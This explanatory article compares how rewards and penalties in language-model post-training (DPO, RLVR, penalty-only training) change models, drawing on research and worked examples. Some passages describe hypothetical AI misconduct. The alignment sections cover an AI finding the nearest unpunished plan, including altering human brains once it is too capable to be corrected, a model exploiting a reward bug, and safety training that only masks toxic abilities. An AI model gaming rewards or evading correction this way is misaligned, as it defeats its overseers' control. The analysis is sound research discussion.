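# Rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones: what each teaches a language model

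## How a reward and a penalty change a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. During pretraining, it learns to predict a very large amount of ordinary text. During post-training, developers adjust it to make its answers correct, useful and safe. In much of post-training, a person, a checking program or another model marks one output as good and another as bad, and a training step then raises the probability of the good one, lowers the probability of the bad one, or does both.

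A reward raises the probability of an output and a penalty lowers it, but the two carry different information. A good output is an example to copy, while a bad output rules out only one of an enormous number of possibilities, most of them also bad, and doesn't show the model what to produce instead. Since 2025, researchers have trained models on nothing but their own wrong answers and seen them improve at mathematics, even though this reasoning suggests that penalties alone should teach very little. These results raise the question of what each signal teaches, and how far the change reaches beyond the outputs used in training.

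### From scores to probabilities

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has already written, a model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats until the response is complete. (Papers also call a response a "rollout".) The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Since the probabilities at each step sum to 1, a penalty that lowers one token's probability must raise the probability of at least one other, and the arithmetic of the update determines which.

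Training changes a model's logits indirectly, by adjusting its internal parameters. Developers choose a loss, a number that falls as the outputs improve by some standard, and compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) splits this gradient into two links, one from the loss to the logits and one from the logits to the parameters. The first is simple enough to work out by hand, but the second is not, because the same parameters serve every prompt. A step that changes the logits for one prompt therefore changes them for others too, and anything the model learns beyond its training examples comes through this second link.

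### Three training settings

The oldest setting is supervised training on fixed text. The likelihood loss for a good token is −log p(token), which falls as the token becomes more probable. The counterpart for bad text is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to reduce repetitive output. In their tests, when a standard model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss for an unwanted token c is −log(1 − p(c)), which falls as c becomes less probable. They treated words already in the context as unwanted tokens. They combined this penalty with likelihood training: the token-level version adds it to the ordinary likelihood loss, and the version for whole continuations mixes the two kinds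 of update equally.

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Often a model wrote both responses and a person compared them. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict such preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known shortcut, drops the reward model. It measures how much the log-probability of each response has changed relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. Its loss depends only on the gap between these two changes and falls as the gap grows in favor of the preferred response.

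Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for post-training open models, introduced it under that name and described it as the older feedback method with a verification function in place of the reward model. The model writes several responses to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises or lowers the probability of each. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which a right response earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and every token in a response receives the same reward. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just produced. Training on a fixed dataset or on an older model's responses is off-policy.

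Most reinforcement-learning methods also subtract a baseline from the reward. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average is −0.5, and subtracting it gives each right response a weight of +1.5 and each wrong one a weight of −0.5. If the rewards are instead 1 and 0 and there is no baseline, wrong responses have a weight of zero, so the method never penalizes them. Subtracting the average from those rewards makes the zeros negative, which penalizes the wrong responses. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

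With right-or-wrong marks, subtracting the batch average never turns a right response into a penalized one. With a reward model's graded scores, it can. A response that scores 0.7 is penalized in a batch averaging 0.8 but rewarded in a batch averaging 0.6. Zhu and colleagues give this as their reason for studying rewards and penalties in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the sign of the signal has a fixed meaning. They separate the two by updating the model only on its correct responses, which they call positive sample reinforcement (PSR), or only on its incorrect responses, which they call negative sample reinforcement (NSR). Plainer names for these are reward-only training and penalty-only training.

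### The trouble with "negative reinforcement"

The term "negative reinforcement" comes from psychology, and its meaning changed when machine learning adopted it. In psychology, reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, punishment makes it less frequent, and "negative" means only that something is taken away. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* calls the word "negative" perhaps the most pervasive barrier to understanding the procedure, because people take it to mean harmful. If a keeper steps back whenever a frightened animal stays calm, and the animal then stays calm more often, that is negative reinforcement.

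In the language-model papers, "negative reinforcement" means lowering the probability of wrong responses. In the names PSR and NSR, "positive" and "negative" describe whether the sample was right or wrong. A psychologist would call penalizing wrong responses this way punishment, and *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, a review, lists negative feedback on task performance among the events that punish humans. In psychology, negative reinforcement means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant, so evidence that this works in animals has no bearing on penalties for a language model.

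### One prompt with four possible answers

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt, each treated as a single token. A and B are right, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and C and D are wrong, with probabilities 0.50 and 0.10. The gradient of a sampled answer's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 minus the answer's probability for its own logit, and minus the corresponding answer's probability for every other logit. A reward takes a step along this gradient, and a penalty takes a step against it. Rewarding A with a step of size 1 changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.70, −0.10, −0.50 and −0.10. Penalizing C with a step of the same size changes them by +0.30, +0.10, −0.50 and +0.10. Real steps are far smaller, but a large step makes the changes easier to see.

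| Step | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Chance of a right answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Reward A | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Penalize C | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Reward B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.31 |
| Penalize D | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.97 |

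Rewarding A makes it more likely, but also makes B less likely, even though B is equally correct, because the reward doesn't distinguish unsampled right answers from unsampled wrong ones. Penalizing C has a similar problem. It makes A and B more likely, but raises the wrong answer D as much as B because B and D started with the same probability. A gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative. Zhu and colleagues make this dependence on the model's existing probabilities central to their explanation of why penalties work, and describe penalty-only training as refining what a model already knows. The example supports their explanation only to the extent that the most likely alternative is a good answer.

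Penalizing D, a rare mistake, mostly benefits C, the common mistake, and the chance of a right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.37. A penalty always raises the logits of the answers it did not hit, but their probabilities can still fall when one high-probability answer takes most of the gain. This is less of a concern in on-policy training, because this model would produce C five times as often as D and would receive penalties in that proportion. With a fixed set of bad examples, the penalties may not follow that proportion.

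The last column is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is calculated as −Σ p log p, using natural logarithms in the table, and is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. Rewarding A lowers entropy and penalizing C raises it, and larger experiments show the same pattern. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on open-ended questions and found that right samples lowered entropy and shortened responses, while wrong samples did the opposite. The pattern arises because some outputs turn up in samples more often than others, and it reverses for rare outputs. Rewarding the rare right answer B raises entropy more than penalizing C does, and penalizing the rare D lowers it.

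Other forms of penalty change the size of these pushes but not their direction. The unlikelihood loss applied to C gives exactly the row in the table, because it matches the log-probability penalty at a probability of one half. Zhu and colleagues use the plain probability instead of its logarithm in their gradient analysis, which multiplies every push by the sampled token's probability. The objective they list for the training runs divides each token's probability by its value before the update, so the extra factor is absent at first. A preference pair that sets A against C behaves differently because its pushes on B and D roughly cancel, as Tuan and Wang derive under simplifying assumptions.

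Penalizing several outputs at once can cancel the penalty on one of them. When the unlikelihood loss penalizes C and D together, D's logit goes down by 0.10 through its own penalty and up by 0.10 through C's, so it does not change. D's probability rises slightly, to 0.105, even though D was penalized. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) found that, in unlikelihood training on real text, penalties on other tokens can undo the penalty on a given token, and that the loss unintentionally raises the probability of irrelevant tokens, which may then appear as new repetitions.

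A real response also has hundreds of tokens where the example has one, and RLVR gives them all the same reward or penalty, even if a wrong solution contains only one faulty step. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) points out that stock phrases such as "The answer is" are penalized too, and argues that this adds noise and may harm the model's language ability without correcting the faulty reasoning. However, the log-probability penalty pushes down the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01, which Zhu and colleagues count among the advantages of penalty-only training. Small pushes on very many tokens can still add up.

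When training uses right and wrong responses together, another mechanism may protect the tokens they share. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that, in methods with no second network to score individual tokens, the opposing pushes on shared tokens cancel, while tokens more specific to right responses stay reinforced. In support, it reports that during ordinary training the proportions of tokens that become more likely and less likely are nearly the same in right and wrong responses, and that this pattern largely disappears when training masks the wrong responses. If the hypothesis holds, penalty-only training loses some of this protection, because the batch contains no right responses to push the shared tokens back up.

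### Three things "generalization" can mean

Papers on rewards and penalties often report that a method generalizes, and the word covers at least three different results.

The most familiar test is accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues trained on MATH, a set of 7,500 mathematics problems, and tested on held-out problems from the same collection and on two mathematics contests. A model that does well on these tests has learned something about solving mathematics problems, but the tests don't measure anything else.

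Another is the variety of good answers, usually measured by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is the chance of being right on one try, and Pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 tries. For example, a model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other scores 50% at every k. A model that has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each try scores 40% at Pass@1 but about 98% at Pass@8. To estimate Pass@k, researchers draw a fixed number n of responses per problem, count the correct ones, c, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n would include a correct one. Zhu and colleagues drew 256 responses per problem for one of their models and 64 for the other.

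High entropy helps Pass@k at large k, but the two measure different things. Entropy also rises when a model spreads its probability over more kinds of wrong answer, and a model that gave the same correct solution 256 times would have a perfect Pass@256 with no variety. Pass@256 shows whether training has made the right answer to some hard problem so unlikely that 256 samples miss it.

The remaining sense of generalization is conduct in situations unlike those in training, such as whether a model penalized for one kind of lie tells fewer lies of other kinds, or whether a model that learned to solve equations still follows instructions and abstains from questions it cannot answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, collects cases in which conduct got worse while scores on mathematics and code rose. Models abstained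 less often, stated confidence that did not match their accuracy, and followed instructions less closely. The paper calls these side effects the "RLVR tax". It does not separate the effects of rewards from those of penalties, so it cannot show which causes the tax, but it does show that success on new problems does not guarantee good conduct.

Writers often quote a claim about one sense of generalization as though it concerned another. Zhu and colleagues say they measure generalization by Pass@k, so their remark that penalties play a pivotal role in "promoting generalization" is about solving mathematics problems in several tries. It is not evidence about training away deception. Lambert uses the word differently when he writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalizes far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning, which is supervised training on example answers.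 He is comparing two whole training methods, one of which uses good and bad examples together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties.

### The three views

Three views of what a reward and a penalty teach recur in the literature:

- Penalties suppress the outputs they hit and leave in place whatever produced them, so a model needs rewards to learn what to do instead.
- Penalties alone can teach broadly, because the probability they take from wrong outputs flows to better ones that the model could already produce.
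- The sign of the signal is not what matters, since a baseline can turn a reward into a penalty and back, and the real differences lie in which outputs the training uses and how large the steps are.

These views differ on four questions: which outputs gain the probability that a penalty removes from a bad one, how strongly the penalty still affects the model once the bad output is rare, what the model must already be able to do, and whether the effect extends to situations that no penalty covered.

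## The case that penalties suppress outputs and leave their source in place

The argument is that a penalty makes an output less likely but leaves in place whatever in the model produces it. If a developer penalizes a threatening reply, for example, the update may barely change the model's knowledge of how to threaten people. If so, the model can still make the threat in other words, under another prompt or after further training.

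Two arguments for this view come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both concern agents that plan, and neither was first made about language models. The evidence from language models is mostly indirect. Much older evidence comes from experiments that punished rats.

### Why a prohibition might stay weak

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the first argument in a short post, *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* (2022). It draws on shard theory, which describes an agent's values as many separate learned tendencies, each active in particular situations. Turner calls each tendency a value shard. His argument runs roughly as follows:

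1. Suppose developers penalize an AI for killing people in realistic training situations, and the training works. The AI acquires a strong tendency, active in many situations, of the form "if about to kill someone, don't".
2. Attractions grow because they lead the agent back to situations that strengthen them. A baby learns to drink juice that is in front of it. Later the baby happens to turn towards some juice nearby, drinks it, and so learns to look around for juice. Later still it wanders until it comes near juice, and learns to go where the juice is. Eventually this becomes planning.
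3. A prohibition has no such chain. When it works, the agent refrains, and refraining doesn't lead to more situations in which the prohibition acts and grows stronger. The agent may get a little reinforcement because the outcome was better than it predicted, but not much more.
4. The prohibition therefore stays simple while other values become sophisticated, and it has little influence on the agent's choices about what kind of agent to become.
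5. The agent's other goals, such as making paperclips, are easier to reach without the prohibition. A plan to remove it outright might activate it, because the agent would predict more killing as a result. A plan in which killing is not a noticeable part of the predicted outcome would not.

Turner concludes that developers should train an AI to protect and help people instead of training it not to kill them, because a tendency to help can grow as the taste for juice does. He presents the claim about prohibitions as a guess and doesn't give his detailed reasons.

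A commenter called tailcalled accepted the pattern but explained it differently. In this account, learning depends on how much the agent's choices change the outcome. A baby near some juice gets a reward only if it walks up to the juice, so it has something to learn from. Most agents can easily stay far away from killing anyone, so the outcome is the same whatever they do. An attraction can fail to form for the same reason. A person who always carries a juice dispenser gets juice regardless, and a person in a desert never does, so neither learns anything about seeking it.

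This objection applies directly to language models. If a program marks each response right or wrong, the variance of the marks is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a wrong response. That product is 0.24 for a problem that the model gets wrong 60% of the time, and about 0.001 for misconduct that appears in one response in a thousand. Penalizing wrong answers in mathematics would then teach the model a good deal, while penalizing rare misconduct would teach it very little. But rewarding the 999 acceptable responses would teach it just as little, so the quantity that tailcalled points to gives no reason to prefer rewards or penalties.

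Another commenter considered a prohibition closer in scale to juice, not eating mouldy food. The commenter argued that few situations involve drinking juice but many involve not eating mould, so only the attraction to juice gives an agent a narrow target to plan towards. By the same reasoning, "don't kill" could become sophisticated in a world where it is very easy to kill people by accident. Turner agreed that he would expect the prohibition to become more sophisticated there, but attributed this to the world rather than to the prohibition steering the agent towards situations where it would apply again. He felt that an important difference remained, though he couldn't quite articulate it. The commenter answered that avoiding mould can also take several steps of planning, such as throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them, but that it quickly becomes easy and then leaves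 little to reinforce.

Both sides expect a prohibition to stop developing once the agent can obey it easily, but they disagree about whether this is true of prohibitions in particular or of any easy task.

Another comment, about wording, suggested that "not wanting to kill" only filters out plans, while "wanting to not kill" can generate them, so a developer might aim for the second. One commenter recalled that their rule against lying began with the bad experience of not being believed and grew, through reading about scientific honesty and game theory, into something close to a sacred commandment. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a prohibition that became more complex. It also fits a remark in Turner's post that rules seem most durable when their consequences justify them. A further objection, that the zero point of reward is arbitrary, is part of the view that the sign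 of the signal is not what matters.

The juice story needs some adjustment for a language model. Developers usually choose the training prompts, so answering one question well does not lead the model to more questions of the same kind. Chaining in Turner's sense can happen only within a long response or a long task, where an early step determines which later steps are available. A simpler asymmetry does carry over to on-policy training. A rewarded response appears more often in later samples and so earns more rewards, while a penalized response becomes rarer and is penalized less often, whether or not anything deeper in the model has changed.

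### The nearest plan still open

The other argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets it out at length. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It then turns to cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it begins to look for a new drug. They penalize forcing drugs on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty it goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone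 to edit its goal against its will, it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Suppose an AI has a goal U and its best plan is X. The programmers dislike X, so they subtract a penalty that covers it. The new best plan looks acceptable until the AI can consider more options. The best plan then becomes one very similar to X, changed just enough to escape the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that this happens because the banned behaviour probably scored highly under the original reward, and similar behaviours are likely to score highly too.

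Arbital lists three conditions under which to expect this. First, the system must be searching for something, for example by choosing actions for their consequences, so that when one option is blocked it can find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. A programmer can forbid the centre square in tic-tac-toe and check that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can list every way of drugging people. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because the rules define a win precisely.

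Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with the reasoning. He took it to show that maximizing an explicit goal with improvised penalties attached is a hopeless design, but he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky answered that their disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will end up maximizing something over a rich space of options, which he expected and thought Christiano did not. He said he would edit the article to make clear that the argument depends on that condition.

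The condition matters for language models too. Yudkowsky's programmers leave the goal of happiness untouched and add penalties around it, but a penalty in post-training changes the model's parameters, so it could weaken whatever produced the bad output along with the output. The argument assumes that the source does not weaken. This assumption is most plausible where developers reward finishing a task and penalize one way of cheating at it. The reward still reinforces every other way of cheating, and training can lead the model to them even if it has no goals of its own. The assumption is less plausible for a penalty on a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, since no reward reinforces similar wrong answers.

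The remedy proposed on Arbital resembles Turner's, in that an AI should use only strategies people have approved, rather than any strategy they haven't banned. Rewarding good examples roughly provides the list of approved strategies, and penalizing bad ones provides the list of bans, though the rewarded examples can be just as incomplete as the penalized ones.

### Passwords learned only as rejected text

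In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023), Fabien Roger of Redwood Research tested whether penalizing an output can teach it to a model. His motivating case is a model that finds a bug in its developers' code and exploits it for reward. The developers can't fix the bug, so they give the exploit the lowest possible reward. To avoid the bug reliably, the model may have to memorize it, and it could later use that knowledge elsewhere. Roger calls such knowledge "negative knowledge".

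He used Pythia-160M, a small open model with about 160 million parameters, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. A model that doesn't know a password has, at best, a 1/26 chance of guessing each token. Each password followed one of two prefixes, "regular" or "reverse", and he trained the model differently on three sets of passwords.

| Passwords | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
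|---|---|---|
| Random strings, never repeated | Trained to produce; also the preferred text in DPO | No training |
| 2,432 "useful" passwords, 60 repeats each | Rejected text in DPO | Trained to produce, in the last phase only |
| 128 held-out passwords, 60 repeats each | Rejected text in DPO | No training |

Training had three phases. In the first, the model learned to produce random passwords. In the second, Roger trained it using only DPO, on pairs in which a random password was preferred and one of the 2,560 repeated passwords was rejected. This pushed the repeated passwords to extremely low probability. He froze the second half of the network during this phase so that the model would have to store the passwords in earlier layers, where they could be retrieved in other contexts. In the third, he trained the model to produce the useful passwords after "reverse", while continuing DPO and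 the training on random passwords. He then tested whether the model gave the held-out passwords more than chance probability after "reverse", even though they had appeared in training only as rejected outputs.

The held-out passwords did become slightly more probable. Over eight runs with different random seeds, their per-token probability averaged 13% above chance (p < 0.0003), or roughly 4.3% instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens the gain compounds to about a factor of seven, but the chance of producing a whole held-out password was still below one in a billion trillion. Roger measured the probability when it peaked in the third phase, which biases the figure slightly upward. To check for this bias, he scored random passwords the same way, and they stayed a little below chance.

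The effect appeared only under narrow conditions. It vanished without the prefixes or without the freezing. (Roger writes "first half" once in his results, but his method and figure both have the second half frozen.) It appeared in only some of the Pythia models he tried, and only while the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the rejected set. It also depended on the last phase, in which ordinary training rewarded the model for producing 95% of the rejected passwords. The held-out passwords became more likely because training on the others generalized to them. Roger expected long runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback to give the same result as DPO but did not run them.

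This result partly supports the view and partly counts against it. The penalties did leave a source of the bad text in the model, but they also created that source, since no version of Pythia could have known these random strings beforehand. Roger distinguishes this from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce forbidden text, because jailbreaks usually recover things the model could already write before its safety training. A signal that only suppressed outputs would not have taught the model 2,560 passwords. The penalties taught the model content that later training could get it to produce, which is worse for the developer than suppression alone.

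*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a later, similar experiment with a much larger effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "do not use" wrote vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models fine-tuned on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% at baseline. The difference between the two fine-tuned groups was not statistically significant. The only remedy that worked was ablation during training, which blocks part of the model's internal activity while it learns. However, this was ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of everything in the text, including the code it warns against. The experiment shows that a written warning is no substitute for a penalty, but it did not test what a penalty would have done.

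*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that the effects of negative and positive examples differed in kind, not just in size. Models trained with negative examples became much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and plausible wrong answers were also much more effective in training. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that penalties only suppress outputs, because telling right answers from wrong ones involves more than avoiding particular outputs.

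### Toxic text after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside a model to see what safety training leaves behind. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they studied GPT-2 Medium, an older open model, before and after DPO had reduced its toxic output. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron becomes active when the model's internal state matches one set of its weights, the key vector, and it then adds another set, the value vector, to that state. Some value vectors make swear words and insults more probable. To find them, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 561,808 labelled comments to recognize toxicity in the model's internal state, then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weights.

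They then built 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. The preferred text was GPT-2's own most probable continuation, and the rejected text was what GPT-2 wrote when their classifier steered it towards toxicity. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the parameters. The value vectors that promote toxic words were still there, but the model's internal state had shifted to regions where the corresponding neurons were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together produced this shift.

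To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which widened the region where they activate. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while measures of general language quality barely changed. They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this account. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, is a co-author. They trained GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with DPO. Then, in each original model, they set chosen neurons to their post-DPO activity levels to see how much of the improvement those neurons could reproduce. The scores below come from a different toxicity classifier, so they do not match Lee and colleagues' figures.

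| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and the rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. Neurons that push towards toxicity became less active and neurons that push away from it became more active. Changing four groups of such neurons together nearly matched or outperformed DPO. In every model, though, nearly half of all neurons shifted slightly towards toxicity, so DPO's benefit was the net effect of shifts in both directions.

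The papers conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues' experiment with seven neurons shows that the toxic neurons still work when something activates them, which can be true even if DPO gets little of its effect by reducing their activity. Yang and colleagues also think that harmful abilities remain in the model, "merely thinly masked". They suggest, based on how thinly DPO spreads its changes, that small disturbances almost anywhere might bring those abilities back.

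Both studies are indirect evidence about penalties, because DPO also rewards the preferred text and neither study includes a model trained on the rejected text alone. Lee and colleagues' preferred continuations were already GPT-2's most probable ones, so the penalty may have caused much of the change, but their design can't confirm it. Both groups suspect that the changes are small because DPO holds the model close to its frozen reference copy. If so, rewards under the same constraint would also produce shallow changes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced "wrappers", small changes in late layers that left the underlying abilities intact. Ordinary fine-tuning trains towards good examples, so leaving the source in place does not seem unique to penalties.

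### What punished rats suggest

Psychologists debated a similar question about punishment decades earlier. Edward Thorndike concluded in 1932 that rewarding a connection always strengthened it substantially, while punishing it weakened it little or not at all (quoted in Church, 1963). In 1944 William Estes reported an experiment that seemed to confirm this asymmetry. Rats learned to press a lever for food, and then the food stopped. Adding electric shocks made the pressing decline faster, but it increased again when the shocks ended. In some comparisons it returned to the level of rats that had never been shocked, and in others it rose above that level. According to Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), this result contributed to the view that punishment has only indirect and temporary effects and is therefore a different kind of process from reinforcement.

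Later experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Solomon (1964) says the outcome depends on the strength of the shock. As the current rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, a shock is at first only something the animal notices and can use as a cue. Stronger shocks suppress the punished behaviour temporarily, with complete recovery, and still stronger ones cause partial suppression. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), hungry rats stopped pressing a bar for food and did not resume for two weeks. Only one of four started again when the experimenters withheld food for 47 and then 71 hours. The sample was very small, but it shows that suppression can outlast the punishment. Church, reviewing the field, found that punishment usually made a response rarer, but sometimes did nothing and in some experiments had the opposite effect.

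In 1966, Azrin and Holz suggested another explanation for Estes's finding. The shock might have signaled that no food was coming, so the rats went back to pressing when the shocks stopped. If so, their recovery reflects what they had learned about when food was available, and it isn't evidence that punishment is weak. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* makes the more general point that a fall in lever-pressing alone doesn't reveal much about its cause, because an animal also learns to associate the shock with its surroundings. Likewise, a language model whose rate of bad outputs falls after training may have lost the tendency to produce them, or it may have learned which prompts resemble the ones that brought penalties.

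*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reviews experiments in which animals learned to seek a reward in one setting and were then punished for seeking it in another. When they returned to the first setting, they sought the reward again. The same happened when the experimenters had simply stopped the reward in the second setting. Roger's passwords were rejected after one prefix and partly recovered after another, which is superficially similar, but his model needed further training before any of them returned.

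The comparison with Estes's result is weaker. A rat keeps learning after the shocks stop, and it still wants food. A released language model usually has fixed parameters, so its bad outputs don't become more frequent simply with time after the last penalty. They can return if someone trains the model further or gives it prompts that the penalties did not cover. A shock also frightens an animal, which disturbs everything else it is doing, while a penalty adjusts a model's parameters, with no obvious counterpart to fear.

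*Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* reports that rats punished unpredictably for seeking or taking cocaine held back more successfully when they could also get sucrose by poking their noses into a hole. This suggests that punishment works better when the animal has another rewarded option, which comes close to the claim that a learner needs a reward for doing something else. A penalized language model, however, always has other outputs available.

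## The case that penalties alone can teach broadly

When a penalty makes one output less likely, other outputs must become more likely. If those outputs are mostly better than the penalized one, penalties can improve a model that never trains on a good example. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, the improvement might also extend to problems outside the training set. Two research groups reported such results in mathematics in 2025.

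Such results contradict the intuition, described in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), that there are too many wrong solutions for ruling one out to teach much. That intuition counts every possible wrong solution, but a model that already knows some mathematics gives almost all of them a probability near zero. Suppose the right answer to a problem has a probability of 0.4, one common mistake has 0.5, and thousands of other wrong answers share the remaining 0.1. If training eliminated the common mistake and the other answers kept their proportions, the probability of the right answer would rise to 0.8.

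### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model. The NeurIPS version of their paper adds Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each round of training, the model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems from the MATH dataset, and a program checked the answers.

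Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved about 63% of held-out problems. If it did about as well on the training problems, an early round produced roughly 5,200 right responses and 3,000 wrong ones. Penalty-only training therefore had fewer responses to learn from than reward-only training would, and the number of wrong responses fell as the model improved.

The researchers also trained the model with two standard methods that learn from both right and wrong responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward a response will get and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward of the group of responses to the same problem, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table gives Pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, on held-out MATH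 problems and on two American contests, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 8 tries | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries | AMC, 1 try | AMC, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
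| Reward-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

With one try per problem, penalty-only training did almost as well on MATH as the methods that also used right answers. Reward-only training did slightly worse than penalty-only training on MATH but slightly better on both contests, so neither was clearly ahead. With four or more tries, the reward-only model solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained base model. At 256 tries the gap was 5.7 percentage points, so roughly one problem in 18 had gone from solvable with enough attempts to practically unsolvable.

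According to the abstract, penalty-only training improves on the base model at every number of tries (k) up to 256. On MATH, however, the two models score the same at 128 and 256 tries. Penalties made right answers more frequent there but didn't enable the model to solve new problems, although the base score of 96.9% left little room for that.

AIME leaves more room for improvement, but it has only 30 problems. With 256 tries at each, the base model solved 14 of them at least once, the reward-only model 13 and the penalty-only model 16. A gain of two problems is weak evidence that penalties extend what a model can solve. The evidence that reward-only training reduces variety is stronger, because the same effect appears on the much larger MATH test.

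Comparisons with PPO and GRPO also need some caution. Those runs included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the researchers left out of the reward-only and penalty-only runs because results were better without it. The reward-only and penalty-only runs shared the same settings, so the comparison between them is cleaner.

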